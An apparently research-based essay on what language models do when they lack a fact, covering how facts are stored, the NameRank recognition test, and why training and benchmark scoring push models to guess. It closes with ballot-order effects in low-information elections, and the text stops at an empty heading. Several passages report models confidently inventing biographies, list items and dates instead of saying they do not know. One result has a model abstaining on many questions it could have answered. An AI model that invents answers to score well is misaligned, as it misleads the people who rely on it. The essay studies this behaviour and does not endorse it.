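# What language models fall back on when they lack the relevant knowledge

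## What can a language model do when it does not know the answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large collection of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions better match the text. The weights come to store facts as a by-product. In the training text, "Paris" nearly always follows "The capital of France is", so a model that predicts well has to reproduce that pattern.

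Training text covers the world unevenly, mentioning Paris constantly and a judge in a small rural county perhaps once. A question about something that appears rarely or never in the text is a sparse-data question. Many current models can search the web for the answer. A model that does not search has only its weights and the wording of the question, but it often answers anyway. Its answer may then rest on a surface cue, which is a feature of the question, such as the order of the options or the look of a name, that can influence the answer without being a fact about the subject. Political scientists see the same situation in elections where people choose between candidates they have never heard of.

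### How a model stores facts, and why rare ones suffer

A language model recalls facts through its weights, not by looking them up in a table. Text passes through a stack of layers, each made up mainly of attention modules, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual account of how these parts recall a fact. An early attention layer gathers the pieces of a name into one representation. The feed-forward blocks then add what the weights associate with that representation. A late attention layer selects the item that fits the question, such as a birthplace, and passes it to the position where the model produces its next token.

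*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the middle step with the basketball player Michael Jordan. Once the two words have combined into a single "Michael Jordan" feature, its outgoing weights raise the activation of "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" whenever it is active. Where this recall happens varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-type models but finds that attention modules matter more in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family.

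Each such association takes up space in the model's weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight. A founding year that could fall anywhere in a span of about 500 years takes roughly nine bits to store (log₂ 500 ≈ 9), and reasoning cannot supply those bits if they are missing.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that models do worse on facts that rarely appear in their training text, and that accuracy on these facts rises with the logarithm of model size. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a subject appears in the training text. Page views have since become a common measure of entity popularity, which is how much attention a person, place or thing gets.

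Li's newer results suggest that popularity is too coarse a measure, because each fact needs its own supply of mentions. Li put 1,400 questions of graded obscurity to 201 models. For things with entries in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47% of the time. For things with five entries or fewer the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, few of which give the year it opened. (Li infers this from proxies and did not count mentions in any training set.)

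"Stored badly", though, can mean either that the fact is absent or that it is present but the question fails to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it when given the original passage up to the missing word, and as known if the model could also answer plain questions about it in several wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 in recall.

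*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. They call this token a cue, but it is part of the correct answer, not a surface cue. Some of the corrections may be lucky guesses, because the first token narrows the possible answers. But the models continued a correct first token more confidently than a wrong one of the same type and prior probability.

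A large model has probably stored the facts about anything with a decent Wikipedia article, though it may still fail to recall them. The same can't be assumed for the many people who have no article.

### Which people current models know

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces NameRank, a test of whether models recognise particular people and things. It asks 36 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, what they know about each of 4,685 names in 54 groups. The prompt gives a description, such as "a professor of mathematics" at a named university, and invites the model to reply "unknown" if it does not recognise the name. Another model judges each reply against a reference answer. It credits recognition only if the reply contains at least one specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed or worked out from the description. A name's score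 is the share of the 36 models that pass, so 0.12 means that about four models recognised it.

| Group | Average NameRank score |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers (500–30,000 citations) | 0.40 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
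| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Gold medallists of China's national mathematics olympiad | 0.03 |
| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

The last row is the most important check on the others. Li and Shi ran made-up researchers, founders and medallists through the same procedure, and the models scored close to zero. The ranking of the groups is also more reliable than the scores themselves. When Li and Shi had three different models judge a sample of 538 replies, the order of the groups stayed the same, but the strictest judge credited 42% of the replies while the other two credited 57% and 58%. For computer science faculty, the strictest judge halved the score. The results therefore support the claim that models know professors far better than olympiad medallists, but not the claim that models know 55% of professors.

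The top groups all have names that many documents repeat. Tianshou, a software library, scores 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scores 0.22. A single appearance in a long list barely improves recognition. Models whose training data ended after the release of the DeepSeek-V3 technical report recognised its authors 12% of the time, against 1% for models with earlier data. But recognition of long-established comparison groups also rose by 35 points between the same two sets of models, because the newer models were generally better or more likely to offer an answer.

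NameRank also gives an idea of how often models answer without knowing. Although the models had been explicitly invited to say "unknown", about a third of the some 128,000 replies that were not refusals contained nothing that the judge could credit. Those replies hedged, repeated the description or invented a biography.

### Why the answer still has the right form

A language model can write a plausible biography of a chemist it knows nothing about. The order in which models learn things helps to explain this. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on artificial biographies, each giving a made-up person a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and tracked how well the models predicted those details. The models first learned how common each answer was overall. Their progress then stalled, for longer when the data contained more people. Finally, they learned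 which details belonged to which person.

The stall occurs at the entropy of the birthplaces, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of people with birthplace a. This is the lowest average error possible for a model that has learned how often each birthplace occurs but nothing about individuals. With four equally common cities, it is 2 bits. Such a model responds to any name with a real city, in realistic proportions, but has no information about which city is right.

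As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people absent from their training data. Even when fully trained, they did not go back to the earlier spread of possibilities for such people, though they were less confident than for people they had seen. The models had 44 million weights and were trained on synthetic text, in which names carried no information about birthplaces. Names in real text do carry such information, so the general patterns that a large model learns presumably include which sorts of name go with which countries.

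In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly using Pythia-2.8b. Some attention components responded to "Colosseum" and raised the probability of things connected with it, such as Rome and Italy. Others responded to "country of" and raised the probability of many countries, including Italy and Spain, regardless of the building. The model adds these contributions together, and Italy comes out highest because both groups raise its probability. If the model knew nothing about the building, the second group would still raise the probability of countries in general. The two groups were less clearly separated in larger models.

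### Four responses to one question

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" as its opening example. Lindgren, the author of the Pippi Longstocking books, was Swedish, and "Sweden" is a correct continuation. A model can produce that answer in several ways.

One way a language model can answer a question is by recall, using a stored fact about the person, place or thing asked about. For example, a model can give Lindgren's birthplace because its training text described her life, its weights retained the birthplace, and the prompt triggered its retrieval.

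The same word can be a cue-based answer, which is a stable answer that the model produces from a surface cue rather than a stored fact. "Astrid Lindgren" looks Swedish, and people with Swedish-looking names tend to come from Sweden. A model with no stored facts about the author would give the same answer, and would also give it for an Astrid Lindgren from Chicago.

The model may also guess, giving an answer of the right type that changes when someone rewords the question or asks it again. For example, it might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" but "Astrid Lindgren is originally from" with "Denmark", in which case the first answer was correct by luck.

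The remaining option is for the model to abstain by saying that it does not know. Models differ enormously in how often they do this. Li looked at the obscure questions that models failed to answer correctly and found that GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer rather than a refusal 98–99% of the time, while the small versions of GPT-5 did so only 3–4% of the time. Models do have some internal signal that they could use to decide when to abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* identifies directions in a model's internal representations that track whether it recognises a name, and shows that manipulating them can make the model refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. How developers train and grade models largely explains why they so seldom abstain.

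Rewording a question exposes a guess, but it can't distinguish recall from a cue-based answer, since both are stable, and in Lindgren's case both are correct. Saynova and colleagues show how easily this can mislead researchers. Earlier work on how GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, recalls facts had used 1,209 prompts that the model completed correctly. Of those answers, 510 probably rested on cues such as the form of a name, and 365 concerned subjects so little read about that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Today's models store far more, so the proportions will have changed, but a correct answer alone still doesn't show whether the model recalled it or relied on cues, although the two kinds of answer leave different traces inside the network. NameRank avoids the problem by giving no credit for a nationality that the name suggests, so "Sweden" would earn Lindgren no credit.

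### How good is a cue?

Relying on a cue need not be foolish. Its worth depends on its cue validity, which is how often following the cue gives the right answer in a stated set of cases:

cue validity = correct answers from following the cue ÷ cases in the set where the cue applies

In an invented example, a quiz asks for the birth country of 1,000 people with Swedish-sounding names, 850 of whom were born in Sweden. Always answering "Sweden" is right for 85% of them (a cue validity of 0.85), far more often than naming countries at random. Suppose a model has stored the birth country of 400 of these people and answers "Sweden" for the other 600, 85% of whom were born there. It gets 400 + 0.85 × 600 = 910 answers right. Anyone who treats this score as a measure of knowledge will conclude that the model knows 91% of the answers, when it knows 40%.

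All 90 errors are about people with Swedish-sounding names who come from somewhere else. A cue-based answer about any of them will be wrong every time, so the average accuracy of 85% holds for the whole group but not for these people.

A cue's validity also depends on the stated set of cases. If the same question is asked about 1,000 Minnesotans descended from Swedish emigrants, 20 of them born in Sweden, the validity of the same cue drops to 0.02. Even in the first quiz, it is probably too optimistic to assume that the cue works equally well for the 600 strangers. The people a model knows are mostly prominent, and a pattern that holds among them may fail among the obscure people for whom the model has to rely on it.

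### How far the comparison with voters goes

A low-information contest is an election in which most voters know little about the candidates beyond what the ballot shows. A ballot for county judge may list two names in a certain order, perhaps with a party label or an occupation. A voter choosing between them is like a model picking from a list of unfamiliar names, and the same features can influence both choices. Researchers can test the effect of name order in either case by comparing the results from two ballots, or two prompts, that differ only in that order. Voters can also abstain by leaving the contest blank.

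The comparison between models and voters fails when it comes to mistakes, because a question about Lindgren's birthplace has a right answer, while a vote expresses a preference. Someone who picks her own party's candidate while knowing nothing else about him may have got just what she wanted. Without a right answer, researchers cannot calculate cue validity unless they use an outside standard, such as how the same person would have voted after reading up on the candidates. Evidence that voters follow a cue therefore does not by itself show that they err, whereas researchers can check whether a model answered a factual question correctly.

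The other difficulty is that one model serves millions of people. Voters have different hunches, some of which cancel out, but if a model mistakes the Chicago Astrid Lindgren for a Swede, it will tell nearly everyone who asks the same thing. Answers vary somewhat more when people use different models. Li found that when two models from different companies both got an obscure question wrong, they almost never gave the same wrong answer, while close variants of one model often did. But Li had chosen questions that gave few clues to the answer. When a name is strongly associated with one country, models from different companies may well make the same error, because they learned the association from much the same text.

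## Why does a model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A language model can produce the words "I don't know" as easily as any others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. The changing answers show that the model was guessing, despite the instruction.

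Kalai and colleagues explain this behaviour in two parts, one for pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and one for post-training, when developers train it further to be helpful and accurate.

### Errors that pretraining makes likely

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless at predicting text. Pretraining rewards prediction, so it pushes the model towards producing specific dates in realistic proportions. To work out how many of those dates will be wrong, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with an easier task, which is sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

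error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from the actual frequencies. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the others. The misclassification rate is then close to one half, and the error rate is close to 1.

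The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in a training set gives an estimate of how many are missing, which nobody can count directly. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20% figure applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, but not to birth countries, which a person's name can suggest.

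A language model does not have to invent things. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error, though it would be a poorly calibrated model of text. Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit when it does not know, so they need a separate explanation for why it has not done so more thoroughly.

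### Why guessing pays

Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p > k/(1 + k). An examiner who wants answers only from models that are more than t confident can therefore set the penalty at k = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is exactly 75% sure then averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points by answering, the same as by abstaining, so it should answer if it is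 more than 75% sure and abstain if it is less sure.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The table gives the average score for answering, and abstaining always scores 0. The 25% row represents a random pick from four options. The 85% row matches the invented quiz about strangers with Swedish-sounding names, where "Sweden" was right 85% of the time. With a penalty of 3, a model that knows nothing about any of them should still answer "Sweden" every time. Penalties for mistakes discourage wild guesses, but following a good surface cue still beats abstaining until the penalty becomes severe.

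Few tests penalize wrong answers. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the scoring rule. The researchers gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini does better on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned one point and each mistake lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

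The arithmetic is sound, but it explains the behaviour of real models only if developers choose their methods by such scores. In an experiment reported in the *Nature* paper, researchers had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also cut the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61% and that of Grok 4 from 49% to 36%. Developers would reject the method if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they subtracted a point for each mistake. The experiment does not show which measure they actually use. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because the model abstains often even though the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining when it was released.

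(Comparing two answers also removes only guesses, because a cue-based error will usually come out the same both times.)

### How training sets the default answer

Benchmarks influence models indirectly, through developers' choices, while the rewards used in post-training change the model directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these rewards favour confidently made-up answers, because the people who rate answers often prefer fluent, definite ones to hedged ones, and the automatic scorers trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

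An older experiment shows that rewards can control whether a model abstains. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In two of their runs on trivia questions, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The runs differed only in the score for "I don't know", which was −3 in one and 0 in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained with the −3 score guessed more often, while the one trained with the 0 score abstained more often.

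The scoring argument predicts this result. If abstaining is penalized as much as a mistake, any chance of being right makes an answer worthwhile. If abstaining has no penalty, answering is worthwhile only when 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means above 60% confidence. The penalty for mistakes was the same in both runs, so it was not enough to produce abstention unless abstaining was penalized less.

Kang and colleagues found a similar effect without rewards, when they trained a model to reproduce given answers. They used multiple-choice questions with options A to D and arranged the training set so that the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. Their explanation is that a model cannot easily learn the link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, but can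 still reduce its training error by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. It then falls back on that default whenever a question is unfamiliar.

A model can also learn to fall back on "I don't know". When Kang and colleagues made that the target answer for unfamiliar trivia questions, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions and still answered familiar ones. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to questions regardless of familiarity, it abstained about equally often on both. So the choice of which questions get refusals matters, as well as the number of refusals. By the same logic, training a model on many detailed biographies of people it has never encountered would teach it to write detailed biographies of other unfamiliar people.

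Their default ignores the content of the question, but real models' defaults probably depend on it somewhat. If unfamiliar names in the training data still help predict the right answers, a model can do better by using that information than by applying the same default to every name. This may be why refusal training can fail when a surname predicts the answer.

### Familiar names and the switch for refusals

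To say "I don't know" to the right questions, a model needs some internal signal that separates the familiar from the unfamiliar. *Do I Know This Entity?* used sparse autoencoders to look for one in two families of open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Researchers asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to known names such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to unknown names such as "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers boosted the unknown-name feature, the chat version of the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects.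 When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

The researchers found these features in the base version of the model, which had only been through pretraining. The signal therefore existed before anyone trained the model to refuse, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to refusals. The unknown-name feature also interfered with recall by making the attention components that fetch facts about a subject attend less to its name. The researchers acknowledge that their "known" group may include subjects the model does not know, because it can get some facts right without knowing the subject, for instance by inferring them from the name.

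Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model declines to answer by default and answers only when features that respond to known names inhibit that default. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that it started to answer once the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

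This arrangement works badly when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model still has to produce a next token. It can draw on other things it associates with the subject and on what answers of that type usually look like. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal even if the model lacks the information. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* concludes that a model may confidently misinform people about well-known figures while declining to discuss obscure ones.

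Models often lack facts about familiar subjects, as Li's questions about founding years showed. The language of the question may also act as a surface cue for a wrong answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small experiment posted on an online forum, found that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, presumably because Arabic text mentions Dubai a lot.

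### What older models did instead of abstaining

Models with little refusal training show what models do instead of abstaining. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied the open model families Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their main test had 95 questions, each with at most 15 correct answers, but the prompts asked for 25. One prompt began a list of the 25 colours in the Olympic rings, although there are only five. Another test had no correct answers because it asked for the works of invented people, such as the 25 manga drawn by a "Haru Tanemura".

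Once the models ran out of facts, they repeated earlier items word for word, produced degenerate text (a pattern with small variations, such as a series of nearly identical sentences), or invented plausible new items. Stronger models invented more and repeated less, whether their strength came from more weights, longer pretraining or training to follow instructions. The Pythia models never abstained, and on questions about invented people, made-up answers rose from roughly 15% of the output in models with under a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones.

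Within a single list, however, a model typically began with correct items, moved on to invented ones and ended by repeating itself, so rising uncertainty did not push it from repetition towards invention. A stronger model could keep inventing items for longer before it started to repeat itself.

Attempts to suppress one of these behaviours often encouraged another. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens reduced repetition but led to more invented facts. When Ivgi and colleagues told models trained to follow instructions to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all invented more. The pattern was the same when the prompt did not ask for a specific number of items, such as 25 colours, which clearly encourages invention. Without a number, the larger Pythia models still invented about 6 items per list, compared with about 3 for the smaller ones.

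This side effect of progress makes the answers harder to check, because a reader can spot a list that says "blue" twenty times, but an invented manga title looks like a real one. The study is weaker evidence about current chatbots, most of which have had far more training in when to refuse. Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest models in the study, already abstained in a crude way. Unlike the other models, it often ended its list early or changed the subject.

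### How often current models abstain

The most useful measure is how often a model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The SimpleQA results allow a rough estimate because the researchers also ran the test with an instruction to make a best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. About 90% of the added answers were wrong, so its abstentions had mostly been justified. Without the instruction, it avoided nearly three quarters of the errors it made when told to guess. The same calculation for o4-mini gives about 3%.

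That contrast between two models from one company, like Li's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the small versions of GPT-5, suggests that post-training can make a big difference. But the stronger models in the *Nature* paper were still overconfident. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score mistakes and abstentions. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

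Newer models do not necessarily abstain unprompted. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, on short factual questions. When asked directly, they answered every question and got 39–41% wrong. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scored slightly better than GPT-5.5, which seems unlikely if the test measured only knowledge, so some of the errors may lie in the questions or the marking. The models then had to question themselves before answering and abstain if the result fell below a threshold. In the most cautious version, GPT-5.5 abstained on 15% of the questions, which avoided about 11 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 4 correct ones.

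A model can easily abstain more often if it also abstains on questions it would have answered correctly. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small open models on a mixture of questions they should answer and questions on which they should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did best overall, abstaining on 92% of the questions where it should have and only 6% of the others.

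Even so, Qwen3.5-9B answered only 48% of the first kind of question correctly and got about 46% wrong. It had learned to decline questions that nobody should answer, but it nearly always answered ordinary questions beyond its knowledge. If it had abstained on those, the benchmark would have counted many of the abstentions as unnecessary because the questions have answers, even though abstaining is the right response for a model that has not stored the fact.

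The same distinction applies to AbstentionBench, a widely used collection of 20 datasets. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes it as covering, among others, questions with a missing premise, a false assumption, several possible meanings or an answer that nobody knows. A model can do well on many of these by noticing that something is wrong with the question, which is a different skill from noticing that it has never heard of a particular county judge. Tests with invented subjects come closer to measuring the second skill, and *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones.

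### Blank ballots

A voter who knows nothing about the candidates for county judge can leave that contest blank and still vote in the others. Many people choose a candidate anyway, even though nobody grades the ballot and a blank would lose them no points. They also face no penalty that they will notice for choosing badly.

Whether people answer or say they don't know depends partly on the cues available. Schaffner and Streb (2002), in *The Partisan Heuristic in Low-Information Elections*, found that less educated survey respondents more often stated no preference when party labels were missing. The labels seem to have made a choice possible for these people. But education is only a rough stand-in for political knowledge, and people who tell an interviewer they have no preference may still choose a candidate when they vote.

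People who lack reasons for a choice can abstain even when they have plenty of information. *Do you see what I see?* (2007) used data from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, to examine how people's perceptions of the differences between the parties affect their choices in presidential elections, when news about the candidates is easy to find. The results supported the prediction that people who lack justifications for a choice delay their decision and may not vote at all.

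Removing a cue can make a voter abstain, but a language model that hasn't been trained to abstain is more likely to answer using the remaining cues, such as the order of the names. Researchers who remove a party label from a prompt should therefore count abstentions as well as changed answers. They will find no abstentions if the prompt rewards a definite answer.

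## Does the option listed first win?

A position effect is a change in how often people or models choose an option, caused by its place in the list alone. Ordinary ballots make this effect hard to measure. On an alphabetical ballot, the top name also begins with an early letter, which may itself appeal to voters. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, point out that people tend to like their own initials and that early initials are more common. On a ballot that lists the current office-holder first, the top name is probably also the best known. Researchers need ballots with shuffled names to separate the effect of position from these other influences.

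### California's random alphabet

California has randomized the order of candidates on its local ballots since the 1970s, after its Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that listing candidates alphabetically or putting incumbents first gave some of them an unfair advantage. Before each election, the Secretary of State draws the letters of the alphabet at random to set a new alphabetical order. If R is drawn before A, Ruiz is listed above Adams, and the next draw may reverse them. The draw takes place after the deadline for entering the race, so nobody can decide to run because of it. Among contests with the same number of candidates, the candidates listed first should on average be no more experienced or popular than the rest.

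Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, estimate the effect with this regression:

vote share_ic = β × First_ic + θ_N + ΓX_ic + ε_ic

First_ic is 1 if candidate i is listed first in contest c and 0 otherwise, so β is the gain from being listed first. θ_N is a fixed effect, a separate baseline for each number of candidates. X_ic holds optional controls, such as the candidate's occupation, and ε_ic is the unexplained remainder.

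The baselines matter because first-listed candidates can average a larger share than the others even when order has no effect. If one contest has two candidates who get 50% each and another has ten who get 10% each, the two first-listed candidates average 30%, while the other ten average (50 + 9 × 10) ÷ 10 = 14%. The 16-point gap arises only because a candidate in a small contest is more likely both to be listed first and to get a large share.

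Candidates listed first do better in real elections. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) studied 29,076 Californian local elections held between 1995 and 2021. First-listed candidates averaged 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%, but the gain from being first fell to between 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points after controlling for the number of candidates. Candidates listed first were 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to win.

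Among candidates who did not already hold the office, the gain was 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. The researchers inferred race from names, so some candidates will be misclassified. The chance of winning rose by almost nine points for non-white women and by just under 2.5 for white men. Freeder and colleagues suggest that being first helps most when a candidate would otherwise get little attention, though they cannot test this directly with election results.

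Firoozi and Carney found almost the same overall gain, 1.5 points, in about 23,000 contests. This is not independent confirmation, because both teams used the same archive of election results and mostly the same years. Their more useful finding is how much the gain varies by office:

| Office | Gain from being listed first (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mayor | −0.1 |
| County supervisor | 1.2 |
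| City council | 1.3 |
| School board | 1.9 |
| Public finance officer | 4.0 |
| School superintendent | 4.0 |

The estimate for superintendents is rough, since the difference between it and the estimate for mayors has a standard error of about 2 points. But the general pattern also appears when offices are grouped by level of government or by how often people search for them on Google.

An older natural experiment in Ohio had similar results. In 1992, three large counties rotated the order of names from precinct to precinct, so each candidate was listed first in some places and lower in others. Miller and Krosnick found statistically significant order effects in 57 of 118 races, nearly all favouring the first name, by 2.5 points on average. That average is probably too high for races in general because it leaves out those without a significant effect. In two-candidate races, the significant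 gains averaged 2.7 points, while the non-significant ones that favoured the first name averaged 1.1. The effects were larger where the ballot showed no party labels, where newspapers had given the race little coverage and where no incumbent was running. George Bush, Bill Clinton and Ross Perot, the leading presidential candidates that year, gained no significant advantage from their position on the ballot in any of the three counties.

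### Why the first name gains

One explanation is that voters who know little about a contest read down the list and stop at the first acceptable name. Another is that voters consider every name but think of more reasons to support the early ones. Miller and Krosnick argue that people usually look for reasons to choose an option rather than reject it, and that they get tired as they go. If a voter can only think of objections, the same fatigue should help the last name instead.

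A third account, rational inattention, is that voters give a contest their attention when it is worth the effort. The effect of order should then be small for important offices and large for obscure ones, as the table shows. Order should also matter more on long lists, which take more effort to read. Firoozi and Carney found some support for this. The candidate listed last also gained about 0.6 points in contests with five or more candidates, but had no significant gain in contests with three or four.

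This evidence does not show that voters weigh the effort of learning about candidates against the benefit. People hear about candidates for mayor whether or not they choose to follow the race, and that alone could make the order of names unimportant. Rational inattention also explains more about how much attention voters give than about why the candidate listed first should benefit.

Californian ballots print an occupation next to each name, and Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first helped candidates much more if their occupation suited the office. In school contests, educators gained 3.0 points from being first and other candidates 1.7. In city council contests, city officials and employees gained 2.8 points and others 1.0. Titles with little bearing on fitness for the office did not have this effect, and first-listed businesspeople gained only about 0.6 points. Voters may read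 down a list of school board candidates and stop at "teacher", or they may read the whole list but find reasons more easily for a teacher near the top. Either way, they seem to combine a candidate's place on the list with the job title.

Johnson and Miles (2011), in *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, gave 720 students a mock ballot with six invented parties, such as the CTN Party and the XBJ Party, so the students had no prior knowledge of them. Six names can appear in 6! = 720 different orders, and each student got a different one. The instructions were to guess if unsure.

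The parties listed first and last both received significantly fewer votes than those listed second, third and fourth. When Johnson and Miles repeated the experiment with another 720 students and six real British parties, a party's position on the list had no detectable effect.

This result counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which people with no information take the top name, as Miller and Krosnick had predicted for voters who know nothing but feel obliged to vote. The explanation based on reasons still fits, because nobody can think of reasons to support the XBJ Party, but it does not explain why the students avoided the ends of the list. Perhaps people told to guess avoid the ends because the middle feels more random. Real voters are not told to guess. However, in an older experiment that Miller and Krosnick describe, people who had to guess the answers to questions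 that an experimenter had only imagined tended to pick the options listed first.

The advantage of being listed first in real elections therefore probably depends on voters knowing a little about the candidates, such as their occupations. Complete ignorance may produce a different pattern, or patterns that vary by setting.

### Option order in multiple-choice questions

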